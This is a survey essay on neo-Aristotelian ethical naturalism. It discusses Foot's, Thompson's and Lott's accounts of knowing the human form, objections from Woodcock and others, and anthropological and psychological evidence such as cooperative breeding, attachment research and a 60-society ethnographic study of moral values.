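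Glackin is right that we often can't tell how good someone's life is from a medical description of her body. But negotiation isn't much help to someone who can't take part in it, such as a person with a profound cognitive disability. An advantage of Thompson's account is that she bears the human form as fully as anyone else. He says that practical reason can belong to a life form although some individuals never develop it, just as cats can see although some are born blind. The drawback is that, on his account, she still has a defect.

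### Mutants, aliens and a man who thinks he is a dragon

Her case raises the question of what makes anyone subject to the human standard. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, argues that neo-Aristotelians have no consistent answer.

Woodcock begins with mutants. One of our ancestors must have been unusually sympathetic before sympathy was characteristic of their kind, and it would be odd to call her defective for a trait we count as good in her descendants. Foot says that a natural history describes a species at one stage of its evolution, like a still from a film, but Woodcock thinks this means we have to call the ancestor defective.

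On Foot's test, an unusual trait is a defect only if it involves lacking something that plays a part in the creature's life, and more sympathy than usual may not involve any such lack. The ancestors of emus are a harder case, since the first birds with smaller wings presumably flew less well. If their kind still lived by flying, Foot would have to say that their wings were defective, though similar wings are fine in an emu today. That isn't so strange, since the same tall stem can be sound in a Brazilian plant and defective in an Arctic one.

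Woodcock thinks neo-Aristotelians would do better to revise their idea of the life form when mutants appear. He takes them to hold that we ultimately set the standards for a life form, since we bring them to our observations. This view runs into trouble with Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, who believes that he is turning into a being greater than any man and that his victims matter no more than slugs. If people set the standards for their own kind, neo-Aristotelians need to explain why Dolarhyde can't set his own. Woodcock says they can't appeal to his genes or anatomy, because they have denied that biological facts settle what is good.

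He expects them to answer that people discover life forms and cannot invent their own. This seems right. Thompson holds that life forms existed before anyone described them, so Dolarhyde cannot leave his by redescribing himself, any more than an oak could. Neo-Aristotelians deny that statistics or evolutionary history determine what is good for a kind, but they can still use ancestry to decide which kind an individual belongs to, as they did with the seed in Brazil. Dolarhyde had human parents, so the human standard applies to him. The same answer works for Callicles if he claims to be human only by ancestry.

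Unfortunately, this answer leaves less room to revise the standard whenever critics find an awkward case. But it still allows the human form to change. *Changing Our Nature* (2023) argues that ethical naturalism can be both objective and thoroughly historical. When people change how they describe the conditions of human flourishing, they sometimes change the conditions themselves. Presumably it takes communities to do this over time, so Dolarhyde could not do it alone.

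Aliens would fall outside the human standard. Woodcock says that if neo-Aristotelians hold every rational being to the same norms, their view becomes Kantian ethics with an unnecessary account of species added. On a Kantian view, Dolarhyde is committed to moral norms because he can reason about what to do, whatever his species. To keep their view distinct, neo-Aristotelians must say that each rational species has its own norms, which may overlap with ours.

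We have good reason to expect some overlap. Intelligent creatures that couldn't get all they needed from one another by force, authority or affection would need something like promises, and one that ignored its promises would be defective by the standard of its own kind.

But some aliens might not be in that position. If members of a solitary, very powerful species landed on Earth, made a treaty with us and broke it as soon as it suited them, we could call them dangerous and would have good reason to defend ourselves. On Foot's view, though, we couldn't say that they had reasoned badly, so anyone who is sure that they had will prefer Kant's view.

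## How do we know what belongs to the human form?

To call a cruel man defective, Foot has to know that care belongs to the human form in a way that cruelty doesn't. If she tries to learn this only by observing how people live, her description might license serious wrongs, because people have lived by plunder and slavery as well as by promises. If she instead starts from the conviction that cruelty is wrong and describes the human form accordingly, she can't use the description to support her moral judgments, because she relied on them to write it.

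Most neo-Aristotelians admit that they rely on moral judgment when they describe the human form, but deny that this makes the description worthless. Their main defence comes from Thompson's *Apprehending Human Form*, which argues that human beings know some things about their own form without having observed anyone.

### A jellyfish on a distant reef

Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a strange specimen on a reef. It is tiny, with a great many mouths, short tentacles and an upper part, or bell, that spreads over the rest like an umbrella. She takes it for a badly deformed cross jelly, a known kind, and wonders whether a pollutant has stunted it. Then she finds many more like it, both on that reef and on another many miles south, where no such pollutant could reach. She concludes that the first specimen was a healthy member of a new kind, except perhaps for a few broken tentacles.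 She names the kind the umbrella jelly and begins a monograph on it.

Thompson distinguishes five kinds of judgment that the expert makes in her work. He points out that doctors and dentists make the same five kinds about people.

| Kind of judgment | The jellyfish expert | A dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Which life form an individual has | This is an umbrella jelly. | This patient is a human being. |
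| Natural history | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. | The adult human being has 32 teeth. |
| What is going on in an individual | This jelly is swimming upwards. | This patient is growing a wisdom tooth. |
| Goodness or defect in an individual | This jelly is defective in that it lacks a tentacle. | This patient is defective in that he lacks a molar. |
| The standard for the kind | An umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle. | An adult human being is defective if he lacks a molar. |

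These judgments depend on one another. The expert can't tell a jelly that is swimming upwards from one that a current is carrying unless she knows how the bell contracts. She can also recognise the reproductive organs of a jelly she is about to dissect, even though it has never reproduced and never will, because she has studied other jellies.

The expert learned everything in her monograph by observation, and the dentist learned about teeth the same way. Thompson rejects five general claims about our knowledge of living things, which he thinks philosophers are tempted to accept because of examples like these.

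| Subject | The empiricist claim | Thompson's counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of a life form | We get it from observation. | We bring it to observation, as we do the concept of a relation. |
| The concept *human* | It depends on observation, like *white oak*. | Human beings have it independently of observation. |
| Thoughts about a particular organism | They always rest on observation. | A mature human being can think of one organism, herself, without observing it. |
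| Facts about a particular organism | We know them only by observation. | People sometimes know facts about themselves in another way. |
| Facts about a life form | We know them only by observation. | Human beings typically know some facts about the human form in another way. |

Critics often accuse Foot of turning ethics into a branch of biology. Thompson replies that they can say this only by assuming one or more of the empiricist claims. If everything we know about the human form came from biology, an ethics based on the human form would depend on biologists' findings. He thinks the critics may have introduced the coarse empiricism themselves.

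### From "I am in pain" to "human beings feel pain"

Thompson starts with the concept of a life form. His five kinds of judgment apply equally to ferns, slime moulds and tarantulas, which look almost nothing alike, and we can imagine applying them to creatures on other planets. He concludes that we don't derive the concept from what we see, because we already need it to see something as a wing or a tentacle.

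Each of us can also think of one organism without observing it, because "I" refers to whoever is using it. Combining "I" with the concept of a life form gives us "my life form". Thompson suggests that the word "human" refers in this way to the life form of whoever is thinking with it. A Martian who used the same concept would be thinking about Martians, just as a Martian who said "I" would be talking about himself.

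Thompson's argument about knowledge uses an example in the spirit of Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs. He can immediately say what he is doing, although he has barely moved and an onlooker could hardly tell. He could be wrong, for instance if he is confused and the house has no upper floor. But usually he is right, and he has *non-observational knowledge*, which is knowledge gained without observing the thing known. Once he reaches the stairs, someone else can learn the same fact by watching him. Thompson says there are then "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known".

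He moves from the individual to the life form roughly like this:

1. I know without observation that I am in pain, or thinking, or doing something on purpose.
2. An individual can do or undergo these things only if its life form includes the capacity for them.
3. So my life form includes these capacities.
4. My life form is the human form.
5. So I know something about the human form that I didn't learn by watching human beings.

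To support the second step, Thompson contrasts pain with a small scar on the forehead, which one person can have even if no one else does. He thinks a single member of a kind couldn't feel pain if pain weren't part of that kind's form of life. Similarly, a man who had never learned any method of calculation couldn't be doing long division, whatever he wrote.

This is plausible for pain and thought but not for everything people know about themselves from within. Some people see colours when they hear music. A woman with this condition knows that she sees blue when she hears a trumpet, but she would be wrong to infer that the human being does. Thompson could say that she has the ordinary human capacities for sight and hearing, which work unusually in her. But then his argument establishes only that very general capacities belong to the human form, and she would have to ask other people to find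 out that hers work unusually.

A bigger problem for Foot is that the argument also applies to cruelty. A torturer knows without watching himself that he is hurting somebody on purpose, so the same argument shows that human beings have the capacity to hurt one another on purpose. No argument about capacities can show what Foot needs to show, which is that a human being who reasons *well* treats another person's pain as a reason to stop.

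Thompson says he has provided only "an opening, however narrow it may be" for Foot's kind of view. If we know some facts about the human form from within, he sees no reason why ethical knowledge couldn't be a further example. He compares it with the knowledge of the man with the camera, whose thought that he is taking it upstairs is part of what makes this true. Without that thought, he would only be wandering towards the stairs with a camera in his hand. Similarly, people's understanding that promises bind them is part of what makes human life a life with promising in it, even though some individuals may lack this understanding, as some lack teeth.

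Callicles could say the same about his own convictions. He thinks that an upbringing in justice stunts strong people, so that a just man is a sort of human bonsai. Thompson believes that he wouldn't be stunting his daughter by teaching her to be just, provided that his own understanding had developed properly. But he admits that we can tell which upbringings are sound only by relying on our own judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason, and that each of us has to recognise these judgments as the result of our own upbringing and reflection.

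So Thompson has a good answer to critics who assume that all knowledge of human beings is biological. He wasn't trying to persuade Callicles, and he gives him no reason to change his mind.

### Knowledge that comes with virtue

To explain what this ethical knowledge consists of, Lott argues in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* that the virtues themselves give people knowledge of the human form. A conference version of the paper, in *MacIntyre Conference Proceedings* (Lutz, Lott and colleagues, 2009), begins with Anscombe's idea of *connatural knowledge*, the knowledge of how to act that someone has because she has a virtue.

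Suppose a just woman and a merely clever man each owe Sam money, and both know that it would be just to repay him. The woman pays because she thinks that she owes Sam the money and has it with her. The man pays because he thinks that people regard failing to repay a debt as unjust and shun those who do it, and he doesn't want to be shunned. For the woman, the debt is itself a reason. The man knows which action is just only because he has noticed how other people talk and react. Lott remarks in a note that an alien anthropologist could learn this much.

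Lott then argues that the virtues make people good as human beings, not merely as Americans or musicians. So when the woman knows what justice requires of her, she also knows how a human being should act. Lott counts this as knowledge of the human form, even if she has never thought about her species. He adds that such knowledge is part of living well as a human being. Someone with no grasp of what counts as a reason for what would be a defective human being, whereas someone who knew little about oaks would not, even if every other adult had learned all about them at school.

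In the same collection, Bruce Ballard asks whether the clever man might know the human form too. A novelist may describe courage and love in finer detail than most brave or loving people could. Ballard suggests some answers on Lott's behalf, including that the novelist depends on having watched people who have these virtues, and that even the best observer will miss things that someone who lives by a virtue would notice. These answers seem reasonable, but if they are right, an observer can still learn a good deal about human goodness without sharing it.

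Virtue is harder to distinguish from a confident vice. A vengeful man might think, "He insulted my brother, so I'll get back at him." For him the insult is itself a reason, as the debt is for the just woman, and he may feel just as sure of it. He isn't trying to avoid anyone's disapproval. Lott would say that this man doesn't know how a human being should act, because vengefulness isn't a virtue, but the man would dispute that. Lott specifies that he is asking about *knowledge* of the human good, which requires a true conception of it, whereas everybody grows up with some conception or other. So he explains what it would be like to know the human form, but not how to tell who knows it.

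Thompson compares a life form to a language, but growing up human doesn't give a person the authority about justice that a native speaker has about grammar. A fluent speaker of English knows without a survey that "the cats sleeps" is wrong. Fluent speakers can't all be wrong about the grammar of their own language, whereas almost everybody in a society can be wrong about slavery.

### Repairing the ship

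In *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse also denies that anyone can justify an ethical outlook from a neutral point of view. She doesn't expect her arguments to convert a committed gangster. But she thinks people can test their ethical beliefs from within their own outlook, as Neurath's sailors can replace any plank of their ship while standing on the others.

Suppose a man grew up believing that a good father never shows his sons any tenderness. He also believes that boys should grow up brave and able to trust their friends. If he learns that boys who get no affection find it harder to trust anybody, he can't comfortably keep both beliefs. He might give up the one about fathers. He would then be relying both on his other ethical beliefs and on a non-moral fact about boys, which might have turned out differently.

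Hursthouse also relies on facts that can be established by observation, whereas Thompson and Lott concentrate on what people know without it. Her argument against complete impartiality, for example, depends on a fact about how children grow up, which a non-human observer could check. She recognises that the whole project could fail. Bernard Williams suggested that human beings might be an ill-assorted collection of powers and instincts, so that no way of living would suit all of them together. Hursthouse's reply to him relies partly on hope.

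The usual objection to her method is that two different outlooks could each pass their own tests. Callicles might give up his cruder opinions, learn to keep faith with his allies and end up with a consistent outlook in which the strong still dominate the weak. Sailors find out that a plank is rotten when water comes in. The equivalent in ethics would be a need that people can't meet while they live by a certain belief. People who believed that nobody need keep a promise would soon discover their mistake, because they would lose the help they depended on. But a town that lives by plundering its neighbours might prosper for generations without discovering that its beliefs left any need unmet.

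### Saved from refutation, but left with little to say

Critics have often called Foot naive about what human beings are like. John Hacker-Wright answers that she never meant to give the explanatory description that scientists give. On his view, her claims rest on a form of thought we already use when we recognise something as an organism, so scientific findings about aggression or cheating don't refute them.

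Scott Woodcock replied in 2015 with what he calls the *indeterminacy objection*. He argues that Hacker-Wright can protect Foot from the scientific evidence only by leaving it unclear what her theory implies. The form of thought supplies the pattern "the human being does F" and a rule for inferring defects, but it doesn't supply F. F could be "keeps his word" or "keeps his word when someone might find out". If scientific evidence can't help us choose between them, neo-Aristotelians have to explain what can help us choose.

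Woodcock's argument resembles Lewens's argument in *Species natures* that claims about life forms are underdetermined, but it is easier to defend. Lewens must hold that even our knowledge of zebras is doubtful, whereas Woodcock criticises only philosophers who have said that their theory doesn't rest on scientific evidence. Woodcock later included similar worries in his objection about mutants, aliens and Dolarhyde, which *Is Aristotelian Naturalism Safe From the Moral Outsider?* (2021) describes as a synthesis of his earlier objections.

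Some of Foot's defenders answer that we determine F by moral judgment, which needs no further support. *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form* (Jordan 2016) attributes this position to Thompson and Hacker-Wright. They think Foot is not trying to justify any particular account of human soundness, because she relies on moral norms that have no further ground. Jordan, who has defended Foot against another of Woodcock's objections, considers this a weakness.

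These defenders have some reason to stop where they do. Every justification has to stop somewhere, and most people are surer that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than of any premise a philosopher could offer in support. But the gangster who would never talk to the police may be equally sure that talking is wrong. If each side can treat its own norms as needing no justification, neither has a reason to reconsider them.

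Foot's defenders could also accept part of Woodcock's objection. Hursthouse's four ends leave open whether couples or communes should bring up children, and few people would want a theory of the human form to settle that. Indeterminacy matters when it extends to whether we should be just. Anscombe's argument about promising removes some of it, because it counts against a policy of keeping one's word only when someone might find out. But this reply depends on facts about what people can and can't get from one another without promises. A defender who uses it has to accept that some evidence about human life could count against Foot.

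*Neo-Aristotelian naturalism in light of the modal explanatory account*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, ranks the indeterminacy objection as one of the two most severe of the newer objections to the theory. It then considers Moosavi's account of how we evaluate living things. That account may settle what is good in Hopper the goat, but it runs into difficulty with a man who organises his whole life around deceit, so it doesn't remove the indeterminacy about honesty.

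### Could a species live this way?

We can also reduce the indeterminacy by looking for tests that any description of a life form has to pass, whatever we think about ethics. Runge (2024) proposes one in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*. Natural histories describe how members of a kind survive and reproduce, so Runge infers that a description can't be correct if a species that lived by it would die out as a result. He calls this the *sustainability requirement*.

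His simplest example is the mute swan. Suppose somebody says that mute swans pair for life and that each pair lays and incubates only one egg in its lifetime. We can reject this description without studying any swans, because each pair would leave one descendant and the population would halve in each generation until one swan remained.

The requirement also takes account of normal dangers. If a frog's egg has one chance in a thousand of surviving in the ponds where frogs lay, a description that has the frog laying two eggs in its life must be wrong, because a pair would need about 2,000 eggs just to replace itself. A natural history describes a frog that completes its life cycle, but it has to mention that frogs lay thousands of eggs, because most of those eggs won't survive. Runge says that the description is idealised but not utopian. Thompson makes the converse point about the umbrella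 jelly, which lays hundreds of eggs. If even a sizable proportion of them had developed as the monograph describes, the sea would soon have been full of jellyfish.

Runge distinguishes this *internal* sustainability from sustainability in the usual sense, which depends on whether a species uses up the resources around it faster than they can recover. He argues that for humans the requirement extends into the distant future, because people know they can affect the fate of later generations. A trait could then count as a virtue only if it fitted a way of life that helped our species survive in the long term. He presents this as a modest form of *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Unlike many longtermists, he doesn't think we should try to maximize the number of future people or the amount of happiness. A fairly small population that could still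 live virtuously might be enough, even if its life was hard.

The swan example is convincing, and nobody needs a moral opinion to accept it. Deriving a demand on people from a test for descriptions is harder. No swan is defective for failing to think about the future of swans. People can think about the future of their species, but this ability alone doesn't show that someone who ignores that future is reasoning badly. Runge needs a further premise about what people who reason well care about, and the sustainability requirement doesn't supply it.

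The requirement also does little to show that justice belongs to the human form. It rules out "the human being lives by plundering others", because if everyone plundered, no one would grow anything to steal. But it doesn't rule out "some human beings farm and others plunder them", an arrangement that could last as long as the farmers could feed both groups. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and elk have survived even though the bulls fight to stop one another from mating.

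### Is it still naturalism?

If people know what is good in a human being partly from within, it may seem wrong to call Foot's view naturalism. Lott discussed this problem in a 2020 chapter, "Aristotelian Naturalism and the Autonomy of Ethics", and Moosavi replied to it in 2022. They agree that scientists can't establish which traits are virtues but disagree about what follows from this.

Moosavi reports that Lott doesn't think we can account for facts about reasons without appealing to reasons. For example, the fact that Sam needs help is different from the fact that his need is a reason to help him, and the second is a fact about reasons. Lott concludes that a neo-Aristotelian can accept or reject naturalism, if naturalism is the claim that moral facts are natural facts. He agrees with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that the neo-Aristotelian view is called "naturalism" only because it bases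 ethics on human nature.

Moosavi replies that a view with no more connection to nature than that should be called "naturist". If human nature consisted in having an immortal soul, ethics could rest on human nature without being natural. She points out that Hursthouse also insists that human beings belong to the biological order. Foot, too, would have had little reason to discuss plants and animals so carefully if she hadn't wanted to show that moral goodness is no more mysterious than their goodness.

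Moosavi then considers what makes a fact natural. We can't require it to be about something we can touch, since that would exclude quarks and species. Many philosophers require that scientists could discover it, or that we could state it without evaluating anything. Moosavi rejects both requirements by considering an oak. Nobody doubts that facts about oaks are natural. We would still think so if Thompson convinced us that we bring the concept of a life form to our study of oaks, or if we agreed that an oak can be defective. If moral goodness in human beings is the same kind of goodness as an oak's, it is natural too.

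Part of this dispute is about the word "natural". Eckert (2025) observes that philosophers who hope to unify human knowledge under naturalism often underestimate how much people disagree about what counts as natural. But part of the dispute is substantive, and concerns whether goodness in the will is the same kind of thing as goodness in a plant's roots.

Thompson says that a Martian watching us through a telescope could discover that human beings think and feel pain, which we know from within. If the Martian could also discover that human beings reason well when they are just, then facts about justice are like facts about oaks, and Moosavi is right. But then neo-Aristotelians can't dismiss what observers report about human life. If the Martian could never discover this, neo-Aristotelians can ignore the observers, but human goodness looks much less like an oak's.

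Thompson's own remarks support both views. He says that we have no more insight into what would count as a reason for Martians than into what would make their eyesight good. We could presumably learn about their eyesight by studying them, so perhaps we could learn about their reasons the same way. Yet he also says that we can judge what is sound in human beings only by using our own practical judgments.

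The Martian seems able to make the discovery in the case of promises. It could observe the facts about human needs on which Anscombe's argument rests and infer that a man who ignores his promises has a defective will, much as the jellyfish expert infers that a broken tentacle is a defect. This wouldn't give the Martian a reason to keep promises itself. But it would know a fact about human beings that a faithful person knows by living with it, which supports Moosavi. It is much less certain that the Martian could discover everything a just person knows.

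### Harmless circles and harmful ones

Neo-Aristotelians often reason in a circle, but this does no harm if new evidence can still change what people believe. The jellyfish expert needed some idea of a life form to recognise a tentacle, and she needed to examine tentacles to improve that idea. What she saw on two reefs still showed her that she had been wrong. Hursthouse's method is open to correction in the same way when it relies partly on facts that people with other moral beliefs can check.

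We can also safely say that a just person's understanding is part of what makes human life just, as long as we don't offer this as evidence that justice is good. The claim explains what moral knowledge is. Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that we can explain why something is a reason without adding another reason. Foot could therefore be right about what makes cruelty a defect even if people needed moral judgment to recognise it as one.

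A philosopher may use moral judgments to begin a description of the human form, provided that the finished description could show some of them to be mistaken. The study of heat developed in a similar way. People first learned which things were hot by touching them, and physicists relied on those judgments when they began to work out what heat is. Their theory explains heat and also corrects some of those judgments. For example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one on a winter morning, although both are at the same temperature.

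The circle becomes harmful when no fact about human beings could change our conclusions. Suppose somebody asks how we know that cruelty is a defect, and we answer that it has no place in the human form. If she then asks how we know that, and we answer that cruelty is wrong, she has learned nothing. Callicles can defend domination in the same way, and no fact about human beings would count against either view. Hacker-Wright's defence of Foot runs this risk if he allows no evidence to count against her. So does Lott's account of virtue if we settle the list of virtues beforehand and never reconsider it.

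Foot can avoid the harmful circle in her argument about promises, because that argument would fail if people could get all the help they needed by force or affection. She hasn't yet avoided it for the town that lives by plunder. To show that the townspeople are defective without assuming it, someone would have to find out what human beings need from strangers and whether people who live by plunder can get it.

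## What can biology, anthropology and ethnography tell us about the human form?

To judge the town that lives by plunder, we have to know what human beings need from one another. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have collected much evidence about this, mostly without Foot's theory in mind. Some of it supports natural-historical judgments, such as "the human child takes many years to grow up". Some consists only of statistics, which may reflect where and how people happen to live now. The rest is about something else, such as what people approve of. Foot's test helps us sort these findings by the part a feature plays in human life.

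### Children who need more than a mother

A young chimpanzee finds most of its own food soon after weaning, at about five. Human foragers usually wean their children at two or three, but when Hillard Kaplan and colleagues compared several foraging peoples in 2000, they found that young people didn't produce as much food as they ate until their late teens or later. Mothers have another baby long before the last one can feed itself, so a woman may have several dependent children at once.

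Few mothers could manage this alone. The anthropologist Hrdy, the source of Andreou's caterpillar example, calls human beings *cooperative breeders*, meaning that others besides the parents help raise the young. Among the Efe, who forage in the forests of the Congo basin, Edward Tronick and colleagues found that four-month-old babies spent about 60% of their time with people other than their mothers. In 2008, Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed studies of child deaths in populations with little modern medicine. Wherever the data were good enough, at least one relative besides the mother improved a child's chances of surviving, often the maternal grandmother. Only about a third of the studies found that fathers made a difference.

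These figures are statistics, but they support the natural-historical judgment that human mothers bring up children with other people's help. We can see what the help does, much as we can see what a zebra's kidneys do. But we can't read natural-historical judgments directly from statistics. The figure for fathers doesn't show that fathers play no part in human life, since children need more than survival, and other relatives may step in when a father dies. Nor does the evidence about grandmothers imply that a woman who won't look after her grandchildren is defective, since the judgment doesn't require the help to come from any particular relative.

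Women also live long after they stop having children. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan found in 2007 that a woman in a foraging society who reached 45 could expect to live about 20 more years, and that the most common age of death for adults was around 70. These findings show that old age is not a product of modern medicine, but they don't settle Lewens's puzzle about whether the human lives until 60 or 110.

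Whether those later years belong to the human life cycle in Foot's sense depends on what older women do with them. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues found that among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, a young child's growth was related to how long its mother spent looking for food. Once she had a new baby, it was related instead to how long the grandmother spent. Hawkes and colleagues think natural selection favoured long life after menopause because grandmothers gave this help. Neo-Aristotelians need only the observation that grandmothers dig up tubers and feed them to children, not the hypothesis about natural selection.

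In 2023, Brian Wood and colleagues reported that female chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda, also live for years after their last births. But female chimpanzees usually move to another group when they mature, so an older female rarely lives near her daughters and has little chance to help them. Her later years may therefore be more like the blue tit's patch of colour, while a Hadza grandmother's are more like an oak's roots. We couldn't discover this difference from lifespans alone.

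Biology thus gives good support to the claim that human beings depend on care they can't repay at the time, but it doesn't show that they always give such care. Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends partly on how much support she expects, and that mothers without support sometimes abandon their babies. Someone who thought abandonment was also part of the human form could accept all the same data, just as Lewens's two naturalists could accept the same data about chimpanzees.

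### What attachment does for a child

According to the psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, between about six months and two years, babies become attached to whoever mainly looks after them. They stay close to that person, protest when she leaves, go to her when they are frightened and use her as a base for exploring. Ainsworth tested this by watching how one-year-olds in an unfamiliar room reacted when their mothers left and returned. *Securely attached* children may cry, but they take comfort from their mothers and go back to playing. *Avoidant* children tend to ignore their mothers' return, while *resistant* children seek contact but can't settle.

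In 1988, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg combined results from eight countries and found that about two thirds of the children were securely attached. But in Bielefeld, in northern Germany, Karin and Klaus Grossmann had found that only about a third were secure and nearly half were avoidant. Attachment researchers consider security the better pattern because attachment serves to comfort a child and make exploration possible. If they went by the most common pattern instead, they would have to call avoidance the healthy pattern in Bielefeld. Their central claim is therefore closer to a natural-historical judgment than to a statistic. It could still be wrong about Bielefeld, where parents encouraged early independence and a child who ignored its mother might simply have been used to coping.

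The philosopher Edward Harcourt thinks moral philosophers should be interested in research on attachment. *Attachment and character* (Harcourt, 2021) brings together philosophers and psychologists to explore it. Psychologists' descriptions of attachment are partly evaluative, as are descriptions of people as kind or cruel, and Harcourt thinks it would be strange if the two kinds of description were unrelated. If virtue begins in secure attachment, and attachment is part of our evolutionary inheritance, that might support some form of ethical naturalism.

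Harcourt (2013), in *The Place of Psychoanalysis in the History of Ethics*, explains how the connection might work. He places Bowlby in a tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, that relates the kind of creatures we are to the life that is good for us and to what makes someone a good human being. Bowlby and the other psychoanalysts Harcourt calls "relational" believe that people seek relationships for their own sake, not merely to get food or release tension. Their account of development goes roughly like this:

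1. A baby can't make sense of its own distress, but a good enough parent can bear the distress and respond to it.
2. With enough care of this kind, the child gradually learns to do the same for itself.
3. Someone who can bear painful feelings can take them into account when deciding what to do, instead of denying them.
4. So good early relationships help to form practical reason.
5. Human beings are by nature creatures who reason, so this is the proper development of their nature, and it is also good for them.

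If this is right, it fills a gap in Foot's account. She says that a good will recognises and acts on reasons, but she says little about how anyone comes to have one. The first four steps are claims that psychologists can investigate. The last is an evaluative claim about which development is proper, as Harcourt acknowledges. He thinks psychoanalysts were confused to describe their study of the fullest human development as "value-free".

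Harcourt also leaves room in this tradition for people who deny that moral goodness belongs to the good life. So Callicles could accept the whole account. He might have had a devoted mother, understand his own feelings well and use this to dominate others. Denham (2021), in *An Aetiology of Recognition*, offers a reason to think that secure attachment supports moral goodness. She argues that it makes people more open to empathy, which basic moral competence requires.

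The evidence supports a modest connection of this sort. In 2010, Pasco Fearon and colleagues combined studies of nearly 6,000 children and found that insecurely attached children were more aggressive or disruptive on average than securely attached ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups include many children who are gentle and many who are not. So The Virtue Blog's *Virtue and the Bonds of Love* (2018) probably goes too far in suggesting that attachment may be the great factor in moral development.

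The psychologist Jay Belsky raises a more fundamental objection in Harcourt's collection. He thinks early experience prepares children for the conditions they are likely to face. In a harsh or unpredictable world, they may leave more descendants if they trust few people, mature early and have children soon. Belsky and colleagues found that girls who had been insecurely attached as babies reached puberty earlier. If he is right, an insecure girl is no more defective than a summer caterpillar that looks like a twig. Foot can answer, as she could answer Andreou, that we don't judge a human life by its number of descendants. But then biology alone can't show that security is better. We have to add that it is good for people to be able to trust and rely on others.

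Other critics say attachment researchers take too much for granted about human life. *Who has faith (in attachment theory)?* (2020) reports the view of Peter Fonagy and Chloe Campbell that the theory rests on outdated assumptions about evolution and culture. Sebastian Kraemer's paper, also called *attachment and character*, argues that we have to agree on what good character is before we can say that insecurity leads to bad character. People used to prize obedience in children, but Kraemer rates it less highly, because soldiers in the world wars fought futile battles and committed genocide under orders.

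### One reef is not enough

In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists were generalising about human beings from some of the least typical people. They called these people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. According to a survey they cited, 96% of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population.

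Some findings about Americans don't hold elsewhere. Most Americans who see two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, think one line is longer. Some foragers in the Kalahari barely experience the illusion. In the ultimatum game, American students often offer half the money and refuse low offers. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, offers averaged about a quarter, and people almost always accepted them.

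This problem affects neo-Aristotelians even though they don't claim that the majority sets the standard. They are in the same position as Thompson's jellyfish expert, who could rule out a pollutant only after checking a second reef. A psychologist who has studied only American students can't tell which traits belong to the human form and which ones American schools produce. She might learn the difference by studying a few hundred Machiguenga, but not by studying more American students.

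### Sixty societies

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed several hundred features that he believed every known society shares. They include reciprocity, generosity, hospitality and property, but also tickling, hairstyles and envy. Both rape and rules against rape are on the list, so being on it can't make something good. For most features, the list also includes no description of what they do in human life, which is what Foot would want to know.

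It is also unclear how well supported the list is. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, point out that Brown gave no data for his claims and say we should treat them as hypotheses. They set out to test their own theory, that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of behaviour that help to solve such problems. If the theory is right, people everywhere should regard all seven as good.

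To find out, the researchers used a sample of 60 societies from six regions in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how societies live. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The archive's sample is designed to reduce what anthropologists call Galton's problem, which is that neighbouring societies may share a custom because one copied it from the other, so they don't count as independent evidence.

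Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and related subjects from 603 sources published over some 300 years. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then did the same for the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. The readers' initial agreement was moderate overall, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, because the third reader had included sharing in general. The readers resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

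| Behaviour regarded as good | Societies (of 60) | Examples that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |
| Helping family | 47 | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Working together, going to war to defend the group |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Paying a debt, seeking revenge |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obeying people of higher rank |
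| Being brave | 32 | Withstanding pain, taking risks to help others |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | Sharing the spoils of joint work impartially |

Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good. Ethnographers may not have mentioned dividing resources in the 51 societies with no record of it, so the low figure doesn't mean those societies disapproved. Societies with longer records tended to show more of the seven values.

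These results count against the view that moral rules vary without limit. But Curry and colleagues searched only for their own seven behaviours, and they counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval. They also couldn't measure how strongly people held each value. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace.

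The journal published critical comments alongside the article. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers much more than cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. He also suggested that people anywhere in the world would hold you to account for punching a stranger in the face. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that moral rules often leave everyone worse off, and that people choose the rules that suit them. In one experiment, a player who had done three times as much work thought it fairer to divide the reward by contribution, while the other player preferred equal shares. The philosopher David Wong said that moral ideals also include a worthwhile life, citing Confucian rituals that people value partly for their beauty.

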